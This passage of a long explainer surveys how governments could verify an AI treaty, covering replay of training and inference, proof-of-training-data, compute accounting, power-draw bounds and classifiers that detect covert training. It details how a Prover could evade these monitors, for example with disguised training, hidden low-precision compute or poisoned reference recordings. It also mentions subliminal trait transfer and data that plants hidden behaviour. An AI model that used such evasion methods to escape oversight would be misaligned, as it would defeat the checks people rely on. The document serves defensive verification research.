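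In the first phase, both governments approve a list of models and of programs for running them. Network taps record everything that enters and leaves each rack of chips. The Prover divides this record into pairs of inputs and outputs, such as the prompts in one conversation and the model's replies. The Verifier picks some of these pairs at random, runs the inputs through the approved model on a separate replay cluster, and checks whether the outputs match those in the record.

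The approved list makes the Verifier's job much easier, because the Verifier only has to decide whether a known model produced a given reply. Without the list, it would have to decide whether an unfamiliar program, perhaps one written to deceive, was a form of training.

A training run spread over many racks would fail this test, because the racks would have to send each other gradients, which the approved model wouldn't produce in answer to any prompt. A rough calculation suggests that the Verifier would have to replay only a small fraction of the replies. For a model with a trillion weights, one gradient takes up about a terabyte at one byte per number. If the Prover disguises pieces of it as replies of 10 kilobytes each, the length of a long answer, it needs 100 million false replies to send the gradient once, or a million if it can compress the gradient a hundredfold. If the Verifier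 replays one reply in 100,000, the chance that it misses all million false replies is about 1 in 22,000, and a real run would have to exchange gradients many times.

Replaying training takes a much larger share of the original computing than replaying inference, because a Prover may gain something by falsifying just a few segments of a training run. Under an inference-only rule, a few false replies gain it almost nothing. The calculation assumes that the replay cluster can reproduce an honest reply closely enough to recognize a false one.

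Replaying the traffic would not catch a single rack that trained alone and sent nothing out. Plan A has two further measures that make such cheating less useful. First, operators would remove the fast network over which racks normally exchange gradients. They would also have to limit the speed of the ordinary network, which is fast too. At 10 megabytes a second, which may be enough for text, a one-terabyte gradient would take about 28 hours to send. Second, operators would wipe each rack's memory from time to time and reload only approved material, so a rack that had been training in secret would lose its progress.

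Replay is essential to this first phase because it is the test of whether the outputs came from approved models. It does not restrict how people use those outputs, so someone could train another model on them using hidden chips. Replay also gives the Verifier no information about the 1.5 percent of chips that the governments fail to find. According to the plan, a project with so few chips would need more than a decade to get dangerously far ahead. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason for the two countries to finish what they want to do within that time.

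In the early 2030s the existing companies would begin to train more capable models in the monitored data centers. A shared ceiling would limit the models' abilities, and the two governments would raise it at the same time and rate. If the governments used replay for this training, they would need it for a different check from before: whether a run was the one both sides had permitted. Replay could show which model the run produced, but the governments would still need to test the model's abilities to know whether it stayed below the ceiling.

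The AI Futures Project's Plan A would also make all AI research public, which removes much of a developer's reason to keep its methods away from a replay cluster. A treaty that protected trade secrets would need stricter arrangements.

Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. Its writer contributed to Plan A and has recommended grants for organizations developing this technology, so the estimate is not disinterested. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that by the plan's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not yet exist. Both statements can be true, but developers would then have to build those systems within one or two years. Critics also disagree about whether inference is the right place to start.

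### Proposals that leave the choice of method open

Some other work examines whether states could verify an agreement at all, and gives replay less prominence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, analyzes several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that states could verify many of them without speculative advances. Some agreements would need only existing hardware, and others would need major investment in new equipment. The paper also concludes that verifying rules on AI development and deployment in data centers could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

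That sounds more hopeful than Scher and Thiergart's conclusion that most methods need years of research, but in both cases success depends on a large effort that governments have not yet begun. The proposals differ more in where they would control a data center's traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* contrasts the network taps of Baker and colleagues with the "digital perimeters" of the Oxford report and the bandwidth limits favored at MIRI. Replay needs a record of what went in and came out, which a tap can provide but a bandwidth limit does not. However, a bandwidth limit also leaves the Verifier with much less to check, because it makes large training runs impractical.

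The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more general still. Its list of mechanism types includes audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what a developer did, and protection for whistleblowers, but doesn't single out replay. The paper also notes that recent rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on developers to report on their own models, and that such reports don't remove the need for outside verification. Replay would be one way to check these reports.

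The newest proposal is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum released in November. It distinguishes three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Replay could draw on all three, if the terms are taken in their ordinary sense. Inspectors would choose the samples, the matching result would be the proof, and both would depend on recording devices and a replay cluster.

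Shih and colleagues also discuss how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. Replay depends heavily on this step, because the Verifier can test the claim that a certain program and certain data produced a certain set of weights, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding ones acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

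### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Rule to verify | Contribution of replay | What else it needs | Place of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | No unauthorized training runs or data centers | None; inspectors read logs and transcripts | Inspections, intelligence, chips that report their use | Absent |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | No training run above an agreed size | Confirms entries in a registry of chip activity | Chip tracking, a data center that both sides trust | Optional |
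| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on models, data and code, such as tests before deployment | Confirms that declared work is genuine | Power sensors, trusted clusters, a search for hidden chips | Essential to one layer of six |
| *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025 | Several possible agreements, including rules for data centers | Not part of its first finding, on feasibility | New equipment for some agreements | Not prominent |
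| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research | Could make use of checkpoints that parties hand over | Chip tracking, checks on chip use | Possible |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Inference only at first, then training below a shared ceiling | Confirms that outputs came from approved models | Network taps, speed limits, memory wipes, audited sites | Essential in the first phase |
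| Shih and colleagues, 2026 | Concrete claims drawn from shared US-Chinese goals | Could support any of the three approaches | Further research, testing and talks | Open |

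## How can inspectors tell that the declared data were really used?

If a replayed segment matches, the declared data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but the Prover may still have used other data. It might construct a transcript to fit weights it obtained another way, or declare data it left out of the run. Inspectors therefore need evidence that ties the weights to one particular dataset.

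### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this problem proof-of-training-data. The Prover submits the final weights and a training transcript. The Verifier runs a series of tests and accepts or rejects the transcript. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the transcript is true, the Verifier accepts it with high probability.
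- If the declared dataset differs from the real one, the Verifier rejects the transcript with high probability, whatever forgery the Prover could feasibly compute.

The second condition is hard to meet. Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning only had to stop forgers who would use less computing than the original run, but a state might use more. Choi and colleagues also accept that any test that uses much less computing than the full run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few examples. They aim to catch false declarations about a substantial share of the data, and they offer a set of practical tests but don't prove that these would catch every forgery.

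Baker and colleagues took their distinction between faithful and unique declarations from this paper. Replay and memorization tests check whether a transcript is faithful, and rules on the starting weights and data order are meant to make it unique.

### Replaying suspicious segments

Choi and colleagues treat replay as the most reliable test, but it takes so much compute that the Verifier can replay only a few segments. The Verifier therefore runs tests that need less compute on every segment and replays the ones that look suspicious. It also replays some at random, because if a Prover added data to every segment, all the measurements would shift together and no segment would stand out.

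Replay is good evidence only if other data would give a visibly different result. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch of examples, so two different batches might produce almost the same update. Several earlier papers claimed that a developer could exploit this to deny having used an example. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors from known forging techniques with the ordinary noise between honest replays. When the whole batch was false, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest noise in most number formats, and about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format.

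When only one example in a batch of 100 was false, the margin was much smaller, and in bfloat16 the error was sometimes no larger than the noise. A Verifier that sets its tolerance carefully can expect to catch known techniques for substituting data wholesale, but replay is much weaker evidence about a single example. The networks in these tests had at most 5.7 million weights.

### A data order that the Prover can't choose

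A Prover that could freely choose its starting weights and the order of its data would have more room to construct a false transcript. Choi and colleagues remove most of this freedom by deriving both from the dataset itself:

1. The Prover hashes every example in the dataset.
2. It joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result to get a random seed.
3. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights.
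4. Another public generator turns the seed into an order for the examples. The Prover keeps the last examples in this order out of training, as a validation set for later tests.

In symbols, the seed is:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, r is the Prover's number, and ∘ means joining end to end. The Verifier can repeat the calculation from the hashes alone and check that the declared starting weights and order are correct.

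Changing a single character in one example changes the seed, which reshuffles the whole dataset. If a Prover finishes a run and then declares a cleaner dataset, that dataset will require different starting weights and a different order, so the Prover's checkpoints will not match. The Prover also chooses a number that helps set the seed, so that it can repeat an experiment with another seed. It could therefore try about 4.3 billion seeds for each dataset, but there are vastly more possible orders, so it has very little chance of finding a useful one.

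Choi and colleagues argue informally that fixing the starting weights also makes forgery hard. Large networks that start from different weights usually end up with very different final weights, even if they behave alike, so a Prover is unlikely to find permitted starting weights that lead to the final weights it already has. The argument fails for some simple models, such as linear regression, which reaches the same final weights from any starting weights.

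The seed requires the dataset to exist before training begins, which rules out reinforcement learning. If the data arrive in large installments, the Prover can derive a new seed for each. The scheme is also awkward for developers who order their data, for example from easy to hard.

### Testing what a checkpoint has memorized

The seed fixes the order that the Prover must declare. To see whether the run followed it, the Verifier can use the fact that training on an example lowers the model's error on it, usually by more than on similar examples that the model has not seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorization as:

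M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

Here d is an example, W is a checkpoint, and the loss is the model's error. In their experiments, memorization of a segment's data was on average highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, and then faded. The most useful quantity is the jump in memorization between the checkpoints before and after the segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

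To test the order, the Verifier samples examples from a declared segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median for all the training data. If the declared order is false, about half should exceed the median. If 70 out of 100 do, the order is very probably true, since a false one would give a count that high only about once in 25,000 tries.

A similar test gives an upper limit on how much data the Prover left out. The Verifier finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of the jumps for the validation examples, which the model never trained on. About 10 percent of the examples that the Prover secretly omitted should have jumps in this range, and a smaller share of the examples that it used. If 2 percent of the sampled examples fall there, at most about 20 percent of the segment can be missing. If 0.5 percent do, the limit is about 5 percent.

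With a sample of 1 percent of the data, these tests take only about 1.3 percent of the computing used in the original run, not counting replays.

### The 2023 experiments

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. The run had 18,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000. They also tested published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models whose exact data order is public, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. They simulated four kinds of false declaration on GPT-2:

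| False declaration | Memorization tests | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of two runs joined together | Memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join | The weights jumped at the join |
| Invented checkpoints | Exposed them with a 1 percent sample | The validation loss could look normal |
| Undeclared data added to one segment: 50 percent more from the same source, or 5 percent from the code site GitHub | Found nothing | The weights moved unusually far, and replay gave a different result |
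| 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data left out | Distinguished even 5 percent from an honest segment, with a 1 percent sample | Replay could confirm the omission |

The smallest omission in these tests was 5 percent, or about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each segment. Choi and colleagues show that the scores for honest and dishonest segments separated consistently over 20 random seeds, but they don't give a detection rate.

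The omission test worked poorly on the smallest Pythia model and well on the two larger ones. Memorization was also harder to see near the end of training in the smallest model, but remained clear in the largest. This suggests that the tests may work better on frontier models, although the largest of these models had only 1 billion weights.

Undeclared additions to the data are the main weakness. The Verifier can't test for memorization of data it doesn't know about, so it has to rely on replay and on unusual weight changes. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it can't detect copyright violations or data that plant a hidden behavior.

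### What later work has found

Later studies confirm that models keep traces of the order of their training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, studied how to tell whether one model derives from another. They compared how well a model predicts each training example with when it saw that example, using Pythia models and another open family, OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The correlation was tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but statistically clear with enough examples.

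Kuditipudi and colleagues also found what appears to be a false statement about training data. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a dataset from which duplicates had been removed, but its predictions fit the order of the original dataset. The probability of such a match by chance is about 10⁻⁶⁰. A Verifier with two candidate transcripts might therefore be able to tell from the finished model which one is true. This result supports Choi and colleagues' tests only indirectly, because those tests use a jump between neighboring checkpoints rather than a faint trace in a finished model.

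Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, also found traces of the training order inside the model. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on six datasets in turn. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activations could tell the first dataset's material from the last's with about 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they trained the model again on an earlier dataset, that dataset looked like the most recent one. A Verifier would therefore learn more about when the model last saw the data than about when it first did.

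Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested the 2023 memorization method and confirmed that it can't reliably detect undeclared data. Their system records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every training step, and replays a random 1 percent of steps while the run continues. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it almost always detected additions, omissions and substitutions of data at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It lengthened training of a 2-billion-weight model by at most 19 percent.

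Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly over the run in these tests. If each step has a 1 percent chance of being replayed, the system has about a 95 percent chance of catching a Prover that falsified 300 steps, but only about a 10 percent chance of catching one that falsified ten. The practical version also assumes that the Prover can't tamper with protected software running on its own machines. That may be reasonable for academic leaderboards, which Liu and Sharma designed the system for, but it is a strong assumption when the Prover is a state.

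### Checks on the code and the data

The Prover also supplies the training code, which the 2023 experiments assumed was ordinary. Baker and colleagues worry about code that only appears to train a model, and they list further checks in the appendices to their RAND paper:

- **Structure of the code.** The Prover divides its program into separate functions that calculate the loss, calculate the gradient and update the weights. The Verifier connects the functions itself and runs each in isolation. It can also replace the gradient function with its own and see whether the result changes. The update rule has to be short, so the Verifier can concentrate on the part that runs the model and calculates the loss.
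- **Intermediate results.** A replay has to reproduce the numbers calculated inside the network as well as the weights at the end.
- **Known trends.** The model's performance should improve during training roughly as it does in other runs of similar size.
- **Deliberate changes.** The Verifier alters the data, weights or training method and checks that the results change as expected.
- **Contents of the data.** The Verifier compares the data's statistics with those of ordinary text or code, traces a sample to known sources, or has an AI model look for anything suspicious.

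These checks are easier than a general search for malicious code. The Verifier only needs to know how the program behaved on the declared data, while someone looking for a hidden backdoor has to consider every possible input.

Most of these checks are still proposals. The 2023 experiments support the seeded order, the memorization tests and the search for sudden jumps in the weights, but Baker and colleagues describe even this evidence as limited. Some checks could also cause false alarms if an honest developer uses an unusual language or a new kind of data, and performance trends are too imprecise to settle a close case.

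Limiting the Prover's compute would also help. If compute accounting shows that the Prover had no spare capacity, it can't have used more compute on a forgery than the declared run would have needed. This would bring the problem closer to the easier one that Jia and colleagues set out to solve.

### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which other models generate. Even with a true and complete copy of such data, inspectors may not be able to tell what the new model learned from them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes showed the same obsession, although the data never mentioned cats. As the title indicates, the effect may depend on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that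 trains a small set of added weights, so it may not occur in a full training run. Inspectors still have a reason to ask which model generated the data.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the Prover hand over the program that generated the synthetic data. The Verifier could then rerun a sample of the generation and check whether it produces the declared data. The program normally includes another model, which may itself have been trained on synthetic data, so the Prover would have to declare the origin of each model in the chain, back to one that the Verifier has already checked or one trained only on human data. The Prover could also design the program to deceive, so Baker and colleagues expect that the Verifier may have to audit the program too.

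Reinforcement learning makes this harder because generation and training happen in the same run. The seeded order doesn't work there, so Baker and colleagues propose checking that the Prover did not generate the data in a way that would make forgery easier. Nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably.

### Proving that forbidden data were not used

To prove that a model was trained on certain data, such as required safety examples, the Prover needs evidence about those data only. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) warns that a low error on an example isn't enough, because the model might have predicted it well without training on it. A sound test compares the example with others that could equally well have been in the training data. The paper recommends inserting random marker texts, called canaries, and comparing the model's error on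 them with its error on markers that were randomly left out. The seeded validation set gives a Verifier a similar comparison, because the seed chooses it at random from the same dataset.

To prove that a model did not train on certain data, the Prover has to account for everything it did train on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) treats this as a separate task, because a developer could train a model on private data first and approved data afterwards, and the model would still pass a test for the approved data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that people who can ask whether a particular item is in the training data still can't verify that a developer never used their personal data.

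The Verifier must first be confident that the transcript is complete, and then search it for forbidden material. If the rule names particular files, the Verifier can simply compare them with the declared data. If the rule forbids "dangerous" data, somebody still has to decide which data count as dangerous, even after the Prover has proved that it used the declared data. A Prover might also disguise forbidden material, for instance by encoding biological sequences.

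Replay gives only limited confidence that the transcript is complete, because a random sample can easily miss a few false segments. If every sampled segment matches, the result could support a claim that the developer did not train the model mainly on military data, but it couldn't rule out a small set of dangerous documents in one or two segments.

A record of all the traffic into the data center, like the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would help inspectors tell whether the declared data were really used. But a model inside the data center could generate undeclared training data, which would not appear in that record.

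## How can inspectors tell that no computing went undeclared?

The Verifier uses compute accounting to check that the chips at a known site ran only the declared jobs. It adds up the computing those jobs needed, estimates how much the chips did in total, and looks for a gap between the two.

Replay supports the declared side. Once the Verifier has confirmed that a job is genuine, it can calculate the number of operations from the size of the model and the amount of data, or count them while replaying part of the job. The total is harder to establish. The usual formula appears in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing to the US government twice a year:

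operations = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the speed a chip achieves as a share of its peak speed. An inspector can look up the peak speed and count the chips, but in this proposal the utilization and active time come from the cloud company's own logs and billing records. A state that wanted to hide computing could falsify such records.

China already keeps a national count of computing capacity. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), operators report every quarter, and officials inspect at least a tenth of machine rooms and check electricity meters. However, this count measures the chips' peak capacity, and inspectors verifying a treaty need to know what the chips actually did.

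### Three ways to measure the total

Baker and colleagues describe three sources for the total: certificates signed by the chips, network taps, and sensors outside the chips.

A workload certificate is a signed statement from a chip about a job, for example that certain code and data produced certain weights. It could also state how many chip-hours the job took. If 1,000 chips ran for 30 days, their certificates should add up to 720,000 chip-hours, so if the Prover withheld one, the total would fall short. This method could eventually have the smallest margin of error, because the chip records its own work. But its software would have to recognize weights and data that the Prover had disguised, and the Prover must not be able to tamper with it.

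A network tap would have to keep only a random sample of the data passing through it, because a complete record could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Baker and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. If a tap could also send data, it might fill the chips' memory with random numbers and then retrieve them. Chips holding a large hidden model would not have room for all the numbers.

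External sensors measure power or other physical signals, which the Verifier can use in several ways:

| Measurement | Comparison with the declared work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time: hours for which the chips were active | Hours the declared jobs should have taken if the Prover ran them efficiently | The Prover may be more efficient than the Verifier assumes |
| Energy: operations estimated from power use | Operations the declared jobs required | Energy per operation varies |
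| Pattern: the rise and fall of power over time | Hours whose pattern matches a declared job | Hidden work may imitate the pattern |

A few ordinary meters could measure a whole data center's power use, but the reading would include cooling and other equipment. Sensors on individual chips would be more precise, but a large site would need thousands of them and possibly redesigned servers.

### Sources of error

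Utilization can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, the chips and the program. If the Verifier assumes that a declared run achieved 40 percent but the Prover secretly achieved 50, the run would finish in 80 percent of the expected time, leaving a fifth of the chips' time for undeclared work. If the Verifier assumed 50 percent and an honest Prover achieved only 40, a fifth of the Prover's chip time would look suspicious. Replaying the declared program on similar chips would show how fast it runs, but the Prover could have submitted a deliberately slow version.

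Repeated operations also make it harder to rule out undeclared computing. Training programs often recalculate intermediate results because fetching them from memory can take longer, so the hardware does more operations than the declared model requires. If the Verifier allows 1.3 hardware operations for each required one and the Prover's program repeats none, about 23 percent of the operations could be undeclared work. Baker and colleagues consider banning repetition, but this would make training much less efficient.

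A Prover could also inflate its declaration. It might claim to have run the same job twice, which the Verifier can look for by comparing submissions. Or it might pad the declared program with calculations that don't affect the result, and skip them in the real run. Baker and colleagues think this would be harder to detect.

The Prover can report a chip as idle while using it for hidden work. A power meter can expose this if the hidden work runs for long, but idle chips also draw varying amounts of power. Honest work varies too. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 changed by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

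The same chips may also do non-AI work, such as physics simulations. The Prover could move this work to other kinds of chip. Otherwise the Verifier could replay a simulation between two saved states, much as it replays training, or inspect it openly if it isn't secret. Any job the Verifier can't check adds to the unexplained time. If such jobs take up 5 percent of a site's hours, at least 5 percent will remain unexplained, however good the meters are.

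### What a 4 percent gap could hide

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips and the declared jobs explain all but 4 percent of their time over 30 days. The chips have 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million hours between them, so 288,000 hours are unexplained. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about 40 percent of its peak speed, the hidden computing could amount to:

288,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP

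That is more than GPT-3's training took. The 4 percent is only an assumption, but keeping the gap even that small would require good measurements. If the Verifier assumed 40 percent utilization and the true figure was 41.7 percent, that error alone would create a gap of 4 percent.

The same percentage amounts to more hidden computing at a larger site. The table uses the same speed per chip and includes a site with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, like the one at New Carlisle.

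| Number of H100s | Computing in a 4% gap, per month | Gap that would allow 10²⁵ FLOP in a year | Gap that would allow 10²⁶ FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.9% | 79% |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.79% | 7.9% |
| 700,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.11% | 1.1% |

A hidden run at full speed would need only two fifths of these shares. A treaty limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore be workable at a site with 10,000 chips but impossible to check by accounting alone at one with 700,000. Governments could raise the limit, but that would permit larger secret runs.

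The Prover could also combine a gap at a known site with chips at a hidden one, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting each to perhaps half the overall limit. They expect sensors and taps to work best when a small undeclared share is tolerable, probably in the early years of an agreement. Later, better algorithms will let a Prover do more with the same gap, and the world will have more chips.

### What a power meter can rule out

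The Verifier wants to know how many operations the chips performed, but a power meter measures energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how loosely the two are related on Nvidia A100 chips. Calculations with 32-bit numbers took about 13.5 times as much energy per operation as those with 8-bit numbers. The values of the numbers changed the energy per operation by a further factor of up to 1.9. The Prover controls both the precision and the values of the numbers, and the meter can't detect either.

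A Prover could exploit this by doing its declared work with as little energy as possible. The Verifier has to allow for an honest Prover that uses more, so the cheater can spend the difference on hidden work in a cheap number format. Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most that the Prover could hide as:

β = min[ h · (r₁ − r₀) / q + b, (1 − h) · γ ]

- β is the hidden work, as a fraction of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format.
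- h is the fraction of that capacity used by the declared work.
- r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation.
- q is the lowest energy per hidden operation.
- b allows for uncertainty about the chip's background power.
- γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one.

The first expression in the brackets is the limit set by energy, and the second is the limit set by the chip's free time. As declared work increases, the Prover can hide more undeclared energy use but has less chip time left for undeclared computing.

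Declared work in a 16-bit format used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Hidden 8-bit work used as little as 0.51 picojoules and could run twice as fast. Background power ranged from 63 to 96 watts, which makes b about 0.26 after an allowance for meter error. In the worst case, declared work uses 42 percent of capacity and β is 1.16, so the meter readings can't rule out hidden operations totaling 1.16 times what the chip could do in the whole period in the declared format. A real Prover might not reach this upper bound, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid 0.41 times what the chip could do in that format.

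If declared work used 90 percent of capacity, the free-time limit would reduce β to 0.2. But training commonly uses about 50 percent, which is close to the worst case.

Replay makes power readings much more useful because the Verifier can run the declared work under the same conditions and measure how much energy it needs. The Verifier then no longer has to allow for a version that uses much more energy. With this and the other restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, β fell to 0.059. For 10,000 A100s over 30 days, that would still be about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than in the 4 percent example. Replaying the declared work can't reduce the remaining uncertainty about background power or increase the energy that hidden operations use.

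These results assume a perfect external meter, although the experiments used the chips' own energy counters. They also assume that the declared work took place, which the Verifier would have to confirm by replay or another method.

### Recognizing training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) looks for signs of training in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and trained a classifier to distinguish training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. At that false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips doing only permitted inference would have about 300 flagged at any moment, unless the Verifier set a stricter threshold and accepted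 more missed training.

Training is hard to disguise because calculating the gradients takes about twice as much computing as running the model forward. Rahman and Tajdari tested a classifier that detects training against 20 families of disguise, leaving each family out of the classifier's training data before testing on it. The classifier performed worst against evaders who knew how an earlier version worked, catching 43 to 87 percent of their attempts. But it detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is the more relevant case for a treaty on large runs.

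All of this depends on genuine readings, but a Prover that controls the software could replace them with a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for tamper-resistant hardware to protect the readings. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signs of activity in a chip's response times, without trusting its firmware or counters, though such tests would still have to run on the Prover's chips.

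In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 so that they didn't have to rely on the chip's own readings. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It detected at least 99 percent of training under three of four unfamiliar disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed small LoRA updates with a lot of inference, it detected 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during a weight update raised this to at least 98 percent.

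The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. If the same slowdown applied in the 4 percent example, the Prover's 288,000 unexplained hours would yield only as much training as about 88,000 to 207,000 ordinary hours. Classifiers can therefore make a gap less useful even when they don't close it. But where a treaty permits some training, classifiers can't distinguish a declared run from an undeclared one.

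### Checking the chips against recordings of declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The Verifier records a chip's supply current while the chip runs the work the Prover declared, and later raises an alarm if the current looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was inference and idling. The forbidden work was training, sometimes disguised in one of five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running the two at the same time.

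The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The rate during inference is uncertain, because all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours was idle time.

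The method depends on good reference recordings. Kimpson used one set to teach the monitor what declared work looks like and another to set its alarm threshold. If the Verifier left idling out of the recordings entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so the mistake would be obvious. Including training in the second set was more dangerous because it was harder to notice. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to the 340 windows in that set was enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised run completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still flagged ordinary training, so testing it with an undisguised run would not have revealed the problem.

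The Verifier would therefore have to ensure that the Prover does no training during the reference recordings, and test the monitor on both ordinary and well-disguised training. It would also need recordings from several days, since a monitor using a single day's reference flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the patterns on the Verifier's own hardware, which would keep the Prover's hidden training out of the reference. Kimpson's tests don't show whether that would work, because the reference and the later recordings came from the same chip.

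## Whose chips, clusters and inspectors have to be trusted?

A Verifier has little reason to trust a matching replay if it suspects the machine that ran it. For example, a network tap could skip some of the traffic, or a replay cluster could report a match whatever happens. The Prover also has to worry about theft, because it must feed model weights, training methods and customers' conversations into equipment that a rival may have built.

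Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the Prover is a government colluding with all its companies, the Verifier is another government, and each has the best hackers in the world. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would presumably be the Prover at its own sites and the Verifier at the other's, so each would have to accept the risks of both roles.

### Who owns the replay cluster?

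If the Verifier builds the replay cluster from its own chips, it knows exactly which program ran. It can read the code and reject any that is scrambled to hide its purpose. But the Prover has to load its secrets onto a rival's machine. Shielding would slow a leak without stopping it. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden channels, such as radio signals, below kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take only 80 seconds.

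If the Prover owns the cluster, its secrets stay in its own hands, but it might make the cluster report false results. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes a way around this, in which the replay runs on an isolated clone of the Prover's system. One tap hashes the traffic of the original servers. Another, at the verification site, passes only the inputs to the clone and compares the clone's outputs with the ones the Prover claimed. Because the clone never receives the claimed outputs, it has to compute its own. A match shows that the Prover has a program that turns these inputs into those outputs, but the Verifier still doesn't know what the program is. Both sides also have to trust the tap on the original servers.

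A jointly owned cluster would in principle give the Verifier full access to the evidence while releasing only an agreed answer. Shavit's 2023 proposal relies on such a cluster, and Baker and colleagues list building small ones, which both sides could physically secure, among the main tasks for researchers. But nobody knows how to make a fast chip that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the pattern of impurities in its silicon, and the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

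### A design with no mutually trusted chip

Cankaya's 2026 design gives each side its own computers and compares their results. The only parts both sides have to trust contain no logic circuits. An optical splitter, for example, can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. An inspector can check it under a microscope.

The system works in six steps:

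1. **Recording.** A tap on the link between a group of chips and the outside world hashes everything that crosses. It has fixed circuits and no software, and it handles a prompt, a file download and a login in the same way.
2. **Commitment.** The hashes leave through a split fiber, so both sides receive the same ones. The Prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
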